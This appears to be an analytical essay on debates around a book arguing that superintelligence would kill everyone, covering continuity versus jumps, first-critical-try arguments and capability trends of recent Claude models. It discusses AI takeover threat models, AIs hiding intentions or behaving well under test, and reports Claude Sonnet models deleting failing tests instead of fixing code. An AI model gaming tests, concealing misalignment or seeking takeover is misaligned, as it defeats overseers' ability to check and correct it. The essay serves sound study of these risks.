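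### Two readings of *AI 2027*

Collier contrasted the book with *AI 2027*. On her reading, even that scenario's proponents expect several competing AIs to become more capable and power-seeking over years, so that people get plenty of chances to catch them. Harms read the same scenario as an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. He thought the competing AIs mattered only because the race between them makes everything harder.

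Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Progress in the scenario is continuous, which Collier's word "gradually" conveys, but also extremely fast, which Harms's "explosion" conveys.

Harms suspected that Collier was treating continuous progress as if it had to be slow. That isn't quite fair, because her review allows for progress that is "relatively fast and continuous". But in the first version she cited the steady improvement of neural networks as a reason to doubt an explosion, while admitting that it couldn't rule one out. This is a weak reason, since an explosion can also be continuous.

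Each of them also left something out. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the developers slow down and humanity survives, though Harms considers it unrealistic. Harms agreed with Collier that people in the scenario have many opportunities to notice the danger, and added that the same is true of the book. There, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine officials arguing about whether to hold back. The cautious ones prevail for a while, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and someone more reckless runs it.

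Collier later gave a better version of her contrast. In *AI 2027*, she wrote, humanity fails for plausible human reasons and might have succeeded, whereas she takes the book to say that nobody in our position could succeed. This contrast doesn't depend on the speed of progress, so Harms's point about explosions doesn't answer it. It matters for what people should do, because working on better decisions makes sense only if they could help.

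### MacAskill and Bensinger

MacAskill posted his criticism of the book in the same month, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period between current models and strong superintelligence, and that one of their arguments brings in a "discontinuous jump to godlike capabilities". Zvi replied that the book doesn't rely on a discontinuity and that Yudkowsky and Soares are very clear about this. MacAskill may be wrong about what the argument requires, but he didn't hide Yudkowsky's answer. He had already acknowledged that Yudkowsky thinks the question of discontinuity doesn't matter, and explained why he disagreed.

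Bensinger's public reply misdescribed MacAskill much more badly. Bensinger wrote that, as far as he could tell, MacAskill agreed that companies were racing to build something that threatens the whole world, and was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". MacAskill responded with a list of views he doesn't hold.

| What Bensinger took MacAskill to believe | MacAskill's answer | Was Bensinger right? |
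|---|---|---|
| Governments should let the race continue | "I really don't think that!" | No |
| Governments shouldn't monitor computing power | He disagrees, and wants society to have more options | No, but MacAskill admits that he worded this part of his review poorly |
| AIs doing AI research won't speed things up too much | He expects massive acceleration and sees it as the key challenge | Mostly not, though he expects a smaller explosion than some people do |
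| The people who build superintelligence will use it wisely | He expects humanity to spoil the future even if alignment goes well | No |
| Humanity should bet everything on one plan | He wants many measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion | No |
| All will be well if current trends hold | He is more optimistic than many about AI takeover, but doesn't believe this | No |
| Developers should build superintelligence as fast as possible | He has written about the need to slow an intelligence explosion | No, though he leans slightly towards faster AI development at present |

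The row about acceleration is closest to the dispute over jumps. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in a single year. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%. Bensinger could have found this out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, had appeared six months earlier, and it opens by saying that AI could drive "a century of technological progress over just a few years".

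Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, told Bensinger that the summary had looked like "a ridiculous straw man", and that he had suspected dishonesty or sloppiness before deciding that Bensinger was genuinely confused. Shlegeris asked about a line in MacAskill's review that called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't really stuck out to him. He still half thought of MacAskill as unconcerned about near-term catastrophe, and someone like that might call a 1-in-10,000 risk enormously important. MacAskill's actual estimate is 1% to 10%, a hundred to a thousand times higher.

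Harms had seen a draft of the reply and warned that readers would think MIRI was straw-manning MacAskill. He didn't press the point, because he assumed that Bensinger knew things about MacAskill's views that weren't in the review. Both men later apologised.

The mistake had some basis in what MacAskill wrote. He quoted a sentence from the book saying that it must become illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, and called the proposal extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful. Taken literally, that objection applies to almost any legal limit on the race. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion, thought that MacAskill had meant the book's stricter global ban, and that Bensinger had relied far too heavily on one paragraph. MacAskill accepted that he had phrased it badly, and that readers who didn't know his wider views might have missed how worried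 he was.

Shlegeris thought that when a critic says MIRI's argument overlooks some reason for hope, people at MIRI tend to take the critic to be promising that this reason will save everyone. Collier seems to have met the same reaction. She wrote that many readers had misunderstood her, and that she thinks gradual progress means we *might* be fine, not that we will be.

Bensinger thought that people were much less interested in how critics had treated MIRI. His main example was Collier's claim, in the first version of the review, that Yudkowsky and Soares believe current AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that "any work we do now is irrelevant". He said they actually believe the work is insufficient. Harms made the same correction, although he was guessing at what Yudkowsky would say. He also noted that Yudkowsky and Soares call researchers who study the insides of AI models heroes.

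The correction is fair, because a person can learn a great deal about a problem and still not learn enough. Collier didn't fix this in her revision either. She still writes that the authors think researchers can learn nothing from today's models.

Still, people at MIRI haven't always kept the two ideas apart. Christiano complained years ago that Yudkowsky often slides between saying that alignment has to work on the first critical try and saying that nothing learned before then can help. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, wrote that humans and weaker AIs could make "basically none" of the progress needed on alignment during a race to superintelligence. That is very nearly the view Collier attributed to MIRI, though Bensinger's claim applies only if the race continues.

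MacAskill accepted the correction but said it didn't help the book much. He asked how anyone could be so confident that the work, if it is merely insufficient now, will stay insufficient even after developers have human-level AIs to help with it and some extra time. This criticism addresses what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so it is more useful than the sentence it replaced.

### Why informed readers get the book wrong

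Some of the people who read a sudden jump into MIRI's views know those views very well. Shlegeris says in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that when he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he understood them to be arguing that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like today's, because weaker AIs would have little effect before then. He now thinks this was perhaps foolish of him. He now reads them as allowing that the world may have changed a great deal by then, but as confident that the changes won't save anyone. He also says the book has almost nothing about this, which he considers a big hole in the argument.

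Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers, and he too thought its authors imagine a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about this before and still didn't understand why they thought so. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical essay from October 2025, finds that the book adopts a broader picture of how AI might develop, but that its authors still sound as if they have a sudden foom in mind. The writing is probably part of the reason a former colleague, a friendly reviewer and a critic all made much the same mistake.

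The confusion arises partly because Yudkowsky and Soares expect sudden changes, though their argument isn't supposed to need them. In an earlier discussion with Yudkowsky, Shlegeris complained that people on the other side kept switching between "X is true" and "X would be true even if AI improved gradually". Someone who hears both claims in one conversation can easily lose track of which one the speaker is relying on.

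The condition about current techniques causes similar confusion. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the thesis with the condition attached, but has "a huge problem" with how the authors move between that version and the one in the title. Their defenders also disagree about the condition. Harms called it dumb to retreat to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers used only today's alignment techniques, because what matters is how good the techniques will be when somebody builds it. Another commenter insisted that the book says only that nobody should build superintelligence soon, before much more preparation.

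Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics of AI development offer "no standard argument to respond to". This is a reasonable description of everyone who worries about AI, since Christiano, MacAskill and Yudkowsky hold quite different views, but it is a weaker excuse for misreporting any one of them. MacAskill had published his forecast of rapid acceleration, and Yudkowsky and Soares had written that there could be thousands of AIs, so Bensinger and Collier could each have avoided at least one of their mistakes by checking these sources.

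## Whether the argument for catastrophe needs a jump

Collier and MacAskill made much the same objection, that whatever Yudkowsky and Soares believe about sudden jumps, their conclusion doesn't follow without one. Harms argued in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that it follows even without a jump. One way to find out who is right is to check whether each premise of the argument would still hold if AI improved smoothly.

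### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He writes that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could take over, when nobody could undo a failure of alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. If people could go back in time after every failure and try again, he thinks they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

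The argument has roughly five premises.

| | Premise | Would smooth progress weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody will build an AI that could kill everyone, because one careful company can't stop the others | No |
| 2 | If that AI is misaligned, everyone dies and nobody can try again | Somewhat, if people have other AIs nearly as capable to defend them |
| 3 | Developers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, so their methods have to work in conditions where nobody has tested them | No |
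| 4 | Many faults won't show up in weaker AIs, or will come back after developers fix them | Yes, considerably |
| 5 | Developers won't foresee and fix enough of the faults that remain | Yes, because they have more time and better AI to help them |

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, illustrates the problem of untested conditions. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. This isn't a very good test, because the townspeople can still beat him up if he does. Promoting him slowly wouldn't fix this, because even if he spent twenty years working his way up from town to province, there would still be a first day on which nobody could remove him.

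Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it can take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only AIs dumb enough to fall for it.

Smooth progress matters more for hidden faults. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI on a video game called CoinRun and always put the coin at the end of the level. The AI seemed to have learned to collect coins, but when the researchers moved the coin, it still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. The fault didn't show in the original levels, but the researchers exposed it easily by changing one thing. Much of the dispute is about how many of a powerful AI's faults could be exposed this easily, and how many would appear only when it had a real chance to take over.

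*Continuity Assumptions* counts thirteen points on Yudkowsky's list that depend heavily on a discontinuity, including the first critical try. A reader of that essay disagreed, arguing that even if progress is smooth, there will be a day when a new AI has ways of killing everyone that the slightly weaker AI of the day before didn't have. The reader seems right that the first critical try doesn't depend on a jump, but this doesn't show that many faults will stay hidden until then.

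The essay's author replied that people could aim for a world in which no single AI is ever able to kill everyone. The reader pointed out that people and their AIs would then have to build defences against plagues, attacks on the power grid, tricks that start a nuclear war and other threats, each before a hostile AI could exploit the weakness. The defenders would also have to obey laws and wouldn't fully trust their own AIs. Smooth progress may postpone the critical try for a long time this way, but whether it can do so forever is far from clear.

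### What people can learn beforehand

Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list, he denies that this means people "can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" before then.

His complaint that Yudkowsky conflates the two claims isn't entirely fair to *AGI Ruin*, which grants that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But the existence of a critical try doesn't settle whether they will learn enough.

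Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment through ordinary trial and error, because researchers already have small models that show alignment failures, unmet goals for understanding what happens inside AI systems, and open theoretical questions. But he thinks a company can build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem until it is too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

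He also doubts that alignment methods will ever have to go from weak AI to strong AI in one step, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He compares this to breeding humans for friendliness. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly keep working until the humans were far more capable than anyone today. A jump would badly hurt this plan because it would skip the intermediate generations, where faults could be corrected.

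Yudkowsky argues in his list that many alignment problems will appear late. An AI might learn to look more aligned than it is to deceive its developers. If deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of all alignment problems will first appear after it, in AIs that may already be hiding things. Christiano answers that this doesn't change the overall odds much. If developers fail to solve deception, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can study the later problems in AIs that aren't deceiving them. This is a good answer as long as developers can tell whether they have solved deception.

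### The dragon

Yudkowsky and Shlegeris argued about this in 2025, in the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*. Shlegeris had complained that MIRI's account skips a period, perhaps lasting years, in which AIs are about as capable as humans. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy in which you are raising a dragon in your city, and it will be able to burn the city down when it grows up. Whatever you learn from the baby dragon has to carry over correctly to the adult the first time. He argued that this holds whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

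Shlegeris agreed that nobody could remove all the risk. But he thought Yudkowsky was making the much stronger claim that the methods would probably fail. People often rely on things in untested conditions. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Shlegeris then asked when AIs would start plotting to take over and when they would be able to succeed. He saw no strong reason for these to happen at similar levels of ability. Individual humans, for example, are clever enough to plot against other people but can't overpower humanity. If AIs start plotting long before they can win, developers can catch them and test remedies. If AIs become far better than people at everything long before they start plotting, developers can use them for alignment research. The danger is greatest if AIs start wanting to take over at about the same time as they become able to, and Shlegeris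 acknowledged that very rapid progress would make this more likely.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example. Suppose two dozen things change between AIs that can't kill everyone and AIs that can. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, which leaves six unforeseen. Two thirds of the researchers' solutions still work after those six changes, but the other third fail, and Yudkowsky concluded that those failures would be fatal.

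One reader objected that safeguards should back each other up. Suppose three independent safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of working. If all three have to work, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving, but if any one is enough, the chance is 96%. The hard part is making them independent, because a clever AI could look for a weakness they all share.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, raises another problem with the arithmetic. Anyone can make success look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If 24 independent steps each have a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is 29%. The same calculation would make a program that draws pictures seem nearly impossible, because it has to get hands, birds, colours and everything else right. Such programs exist because these problems aren't independent, and what a program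 learns about one helps it with the others.

A comment on the dialogue suggests judging a company by its record of preventing problems. If its researchers have fixed problem after problem only once each had caused trouble, that is a reason to doubt that they will prevent the next one. A record of repeatedly preventing problems gives more reason for hope.

Shlegeris didn't see why two dozen things would change at once if progress was gradual. Yudkowsky's examples of these changes included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, becoming smarter than humanity as a whole, and writing their successors. Yudkowsky doubted that these would arrive one at a time, with long safe intervals between them. He also said that developers were already failing, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models sometimes deleted a test their code had failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris replied that many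 people had predicted this kind of cheating years in advance, and that it seemed to be declining as methods improved.

Shlegeris was arguing about what would happen if progress was gradual and developers were careful, while Yudkowsky was arguing largely about what real companies would do. He said that anyone who expects people to search for every problem and wait for tested solutions is imagining a different society. That is a serious reason for pessimism, but it is different from the one in the dragon story.

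Another participant made Yudkowsky's point with an analogy that seems stronger than the dragon. A satellite has a switch for "test mode" and "launch mode", which run substantially different software, and the law forbids engineers to test it in launch mode. An AI may be similar because it can notice whether it has a real opportunity to take over. Unlike a machine shipped from America to Australia, it may also behave well beforehand in order to get that opportunity.

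Shlegeris largely accepted this. He said the untested situation is scary mainly because AIs might be working against their developers. In that case, he said, whether developers see a problem is closely tied to whether a takeover would succeed. He wants to be confident beforehand that the AIs aren't doing this. Without that confidence, good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence, however gradually the AI improved.

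### Barak's many chances

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, made the most detailed case against a sharp threshold in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares see the world in binary terms. Their book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak says this doesn't match experience so far, because AI abilities have grown continuously. He argues that AIs pass human level at different times in different skills, so there won't be one moment when they become superhuman. In the meantime, he adds, AI assistance makes people better at defence and at research on control.

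Yudkowsky answered him much as he had answered Shlegeris. In his view, the gap is between failures that people can observe and failures that kill them, and "continuous motion between those points" doesn't remove it.

Barak replaced Bob with a series of Bobs who start as interns, become managers, and may one day run a town and then a province. For the critical try to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at all his other work, which Barak finds highly unlikely. If alignment fails, he expects a series of growing failures and says people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

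This offers only limited comfort, because Barak is predicting warnings rather than success. People can ignore warnings, and he says that current alignment methods won't be good enough for future systems.

The replies gave several reasons why the warnings might not come. Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris, described a scenario in which AIs can reliably hide their intentions at one level of ability but can't take over until a much higher one. Researchers could then catch only AIs below the first level, and would have to hope that what they learned from those applied up to the second. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of AI deception added that, as models get better at recognising tests, observed misbehaviour may fall to zero, which would look like progress.

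A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* used invented numbers to show how smooth change could produce sudden behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try when the estimate reaches 23%. Everything looks fine for 22 days. If the company can trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, the AI will try on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company will probably stop it and can then study what went wrong. But the company doesn't know the threshold, and learning from the attempt means taking an 18% risk of catastrophe.

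Some failures in ordinary engineering are also all-or-nothing. A comment on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because cold rubber seals in a booster failed to hold back hot gas. Temperature varies smoothly, but the launch could only succeed or fail. The questioner replied that alignment *might* be like this, but that the book's argument only works if this is almost certain.

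*Challenger* supports both sides. The disaster was sudden, but engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and some had argued against launching in the cold. That is close to Barak's picture of many missed chances, but it is also a reason not to assume that people will act on several warnings.

### An invented example with two kinds of fault

A small calculation shows what smooth progress can and can't do for safety. The numbers are invented and are not estimates. Suppose a powerful AI can have two kinds of fault, either of which would be fatal on the critical try:

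- Early faults also show up in weaker AIs. Without practice, the chance that one remains is a = 0.8, and each generation of weaker AIs lets developers halve it.
- Late faults show up only once takeover is possible. The chance of one is b, and practice doesn't affect it.

If the two kinds are independent, the total risk after k generations of practice is

risk = 1 − (1 − a × 0.5^k) × (1 − b)

| Chance of a late fault (b) | No practice | One generation | Five generations |
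|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 43% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 76% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Continuous progress gives developers more practice (a larger k). This helps enormously if late faults are rare (a low b), but if b is 0.6, even unlimited practice can't bring the risk below 60%. A sudden jump leaves developers with little or no relevant practice, so the risk is high whatever b is. Smooth progress could therefore teach people a great deal, as Christiano and Barak argue, and still not save them, as Yudkowsky argues. How certain anyone should be of catastrophe depends mostly on b.

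In reality, practice would probably change b as well. If early and late faults have common causes, fixing one kind would help with the other, as Barak and Shlegeris hope. But if developers train AIs not to misbehave in tests, some AIs may learn to hide their misbehavior. That would turn early faults into late ones, so b would rise while test results improved. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly told Barak that each generation may look better aligned than the last even as the kinds of misalignment that nobody can test for get worse.

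The example also includes only one critical try. A commenter on Barak's post pointed out that developers might align one superintelligence and then build a smarter one the following year. People would have to succeed every time, since a single failure could be catastrophic. If five successive generations each carried an independent 7% risk, the total risk would be about 30%. The risks may well not be independent, since an aligned superintelligence could help to align the next one, but gradual progress can add critical tries as well as opportunities to practice.

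### When abilities outrun the safeguards

Smooth growth can also be dangerous because of its speed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare what AI can do with what people can control:

gap = AI's consequential abilities − society's ability to control them

If AI abilities grow faster than the controls on them, they can overtake those controls even when both grow smoothly. Suppose the controls start 20 points ahead and gain 6 points a year, while the abilities gain 10. The abilities catch up after five years. If they gain 30 points a year instead, they catch up in ten months.

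Sienicki and Sienicki warn against reading too much into the rate argument. Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, a widening gap between them may still leave a safe margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The argument therefore shows how catastrophe could happen without a jump, but not that it will.

Kokotajlo holds a version of this view. He told Barak that he, too, expects fairly continuous progress, but so fast that no AI will scheme against its company, take over a data centre and get caught before another one succeeds. If he expected incidents like that, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs of that level. In the invented example, very fast progress makes k small.

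Christiano agrees with much of this. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that AI would probably go from having large effects on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years rather than decades, and possibly in months, and that this makes alignment harder. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff as he defines it.

But AI can speed up work on safeguards too. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. One of Shlegeris's allies in the dragon discussion roughly estimated that if a company had AIs doing three million years of human labour per year and devoted a fifth of it to alignment, two months would produce as much alignment work as 10,000 top experts could do in eight years.

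The calculation assumes that these AIs are already aligned well enough to do honest work that people find hard to check. A MIRI employee replied that this comes close to assuming the answer. The employee also saw no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as it helps research on making AI more capable. Still, the calculation shows that AIs could do a lot of useful work even during a short transition to superintelligence, so such a transition is much more dangerous if people enter it with AIs they can't trust.

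### Possible, likely and nearly certain

A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI.

Catastrophe is possible without a jump. Barak himself accepts that if a future society relied heavily on AIs and they all turned malicious at once, they could quite possibly cause human extinction. *Continuity Assumptions* describes gradual progress in which people align each AI almost perfectly but still end up powerless, with no idea what is happening in the world. Neither possibility requires a break in any trend, and either would be bad enough to justify great caution.

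It is harder to say whether catastrophe is likely without a jump. Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, and someone on his side of the discussion thought that having three years with near-human AIs would make a takeover about a third as likely. A person could reasonably give a higher number than Shlegeris by expecting AIs to hide their faults well, companies to ignore warnings, or progress to be too fast for much practice. None of these arguments needs a discontinuity, but they depend on evidence about AIs and companies, and the existence of a critical try doesn't by itself establish the odds.

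Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives a more modest argument. It argues that too many things have to go right for anyone to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will end well, so the chance of ruin is at least 10%. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't make this argument and that he wasn't disputing it. A 10% chance of ruin would be an excellent reason to slow down, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

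Someone can also be nearly certain of catastrophe without expecting a jump, but a jump makes that view much easier to defend. In the invented example, for the total risk to reach 95%, b has to be only 0.75 if developers get no practice, but about 0.95 after five generations of practice. Anyone who expects smooth progress and is still nearly certain of catastrophe therefore needs a strong reason to think that late faults are almost unavoidable, or that developers will waste nearly all their practice.

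*IABIED Book Review* suggests one possible reason. People can be confident of losing a lottery without knowing which number will win, and they might be equally confident that an AI won't end up with safe goals if such goals are very rare among all the goals it could have. But developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. They train it, test it and change the training when they dislike the results, so the comparison works only if this barely improves the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that it won't improve them much, but the lottery and dragon examples don't show that.

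## Whether measured jumps in AI ability are real breaks

How much useful practice developers get before the first critical try depends on whether dangerous abilities appear gradually in weaker systems. Researchers have measured apparently sudden gains several times. Some came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Others seem real, though far smaller than the gain that people who hold the jump view expect.

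### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The first well-known evidence of sudden jumps came from comparing language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size up.

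In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues noted that most reported jumps were measured with scores that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the sudden gain became gradual. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough score.

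Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model earns the point only if it gets every step right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so its score is close to zero even though it has already learned a good deal. Most of the rise in its score comes as its accuracy on each step goes from 80% to 100%.

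Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring might have this effect. They doubted that it explained everything, because they also saw sudden gains on some tasks that didn't need a long answer. The matter isn't fully settled, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments, still lists the sometimes unpredictable emergence of new abilities among the difficulties of managing AI. This is compatible with what Schaeffer and colleagues found, because a smooth curve helps forecasters only if they track the right quantity and know at what level it becomes useful.

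Strict scoring is also often the right choice, because many jobs are worth nothing until they are finished. In one Anthropic test, a model receives crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn them into a working attack. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model, gives both strict and lenient scores. The strongest model in the comparison is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

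| Model | At least partial success | Complete attack | Partial successes that became complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |

The lenient scores rise in fairly even steps, while the strict score leaps from 8.8% to 70.8%. The last column suggests that the leap is not just another scoring artefact, because the earlier models could often make a start but almost never finished, whereas Mythos Preview usually did. Although strict scoring can create a jump, lenient scoring can therefore also hide one. If finishing itself takes many small steps, as it may, a still finer score might make the improvement look gradual again. The improvement would still matter to anyone defending a browser, because an attack does no harm unless it fully works, and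 then it does a great deal.

### Mythos Preview and the old trend

Mythos Preview is the best-documented candidate for a recent jump in general ability. Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The company's best models had followed a nearly straight line for about two years, rising 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. By AI Impacts' formula,

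5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years

so the discontinuity was about five months.

The estimate is rough. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview says that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, so the score rests on few results. A later calculation gave an estimate of 158.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the trend line is exactly right, the jump could be anywhere from about three to nine months. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

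Anthropic also calculated how much faster its models were improving than before. It split the history at some earlier model, fitted one straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The answer was anywhere between 1.9 and 4.3, depending on where the split came. The range looks alarming, but it follows from simple arithmetic:

apparent speed-up = 1 + jump ÷ (old slope × length of the later part)

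If the later part starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, the old trend would have added only 2.3 points in that time, so an additional jump of 5.8 points makes progress look about 3.6 times as fast. If it starts with Opus 4.5, which came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the same jump makes progress look about 2.1 times as fast. Over a whole year, the factor would be 1.4. Anthropic's own figures differ a little because fitted lines don't pass exactly through the points. A single jump will always look like a dramatic acceleration if measured over a short enough period, so neither 1.9 nor 4.3 is a good forecast of the next year's progress.

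### What the next models showed

If the jump was a one-off, later models should stay about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview was, but if progress has lastingly accelerated, they should keep moving further above it.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. This is weak evidence for some readers' view that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research, because Opus 4.7 was a smaller model and came out too soon to have benefited much. It does suggest that whatever improved Mythos Preview hadn't yet reached Anthropic's other products.

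The larger models that followed are more informative. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, a score of 161.3, 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on the same calibration. METR's outside tests of the model were also consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. On a later calibration, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5. The total gain between April and September was therefore about 5 points, compared with about 5.5 expected at the old rate. A pace 1.9 times as fast would have produced about 10 points, and one 4.3 times as fast about 24.

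The error bars extend about three or four points downward and four to seven points upward, so the milder acceleration is still possible, but the scores fit the old pace much better. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the jump was probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". Grace noticed that in older technologies, changes of pace usually came with jumps. Anyone who relied on that pattern in April would have expected faster progress afterwards, but on this measure the pace didn't increase.

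Anthropic attributes the jump to human research and has kept the details secret. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the company had worked out how to make good use of a larger model. He thinks Mythos Preview is roughly as capable as its size and date would suggest, but that being able to increase size again was itself a break in the trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he saw Opus 4.7's return to the trend line as further support, since it gave a rough idea of how much the extra size had helped.

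Size probably isn't the whole explanation. In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, level with Mythos 5 and well above the old trend line that earlier Opus models had followed. The Mythos models had held their advantage for about three months before a model from the smaller Opus family matched it. Anthropic may have found a way to pass on what the larger models had learned, or the original advance may never have depended only on size. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive at the time.

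### One company or the whole field

All these figures compare Anthropic's models with its own earlier ones. Ramez Naam put Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's public scale and argued that Anthropic had mostly caught up with its rivals. Its models had usually scored well below OpenAI's, and now one was narrowly ahead. On his reading, the jump changed which company was leading, but AI progress as a whole had hardly sped up.

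Public scores support this. Epoch AI's page on *Claude Opus 4.7* lists an ECI score of 160 for the model OpenAI released in March 2026 and 156 for the one Anthropic released in February. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, used published test results to estimate that Mythos Preview would score between 160.4 and 161.5. So Anthropic's best score rose by around five points in two months, but the best score from any company rose by perhaps one. The analysis puts Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of the trend for all companies, though the range on one of its calculations includes no lead. It also notes that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on a mathematics contest for American school students. That was a very large improvement for Anthropic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95%.

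The release dates may also exaggerate the lead. The analysis dates most models from the day anyone could buy them, but Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. If rivals had similar unannounced models at the time, the comparison is unfair to them.

Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful. Zvi thought it was, but still preferred to compare Claude models with one another. He reasoned that Claude models have particular weaknesses that lower their ECI scores. Mythos Preview presumably has the same weaknesses, so if it no longer scores below its rivals, something important has changed.

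Both comparisons seem legitimate, but for different purposes. The trend for all companies is the better guide to how capable the world's best AI will be next year, because a company that catches up doesn't move the frontier much. Anthropic's own trend is more useful for judging whether a developer can find that its new model is much stronger than it had planned for. That possibility matters a good deal for safety, since each company designs its safeguards mainly around its own models.

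### Different answers about hacking

Two estimates of Mythos Preview's hacking ability seem to conflict. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cybersecurity tests available in May and found that the model was less than a month ahead of the trend, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three.

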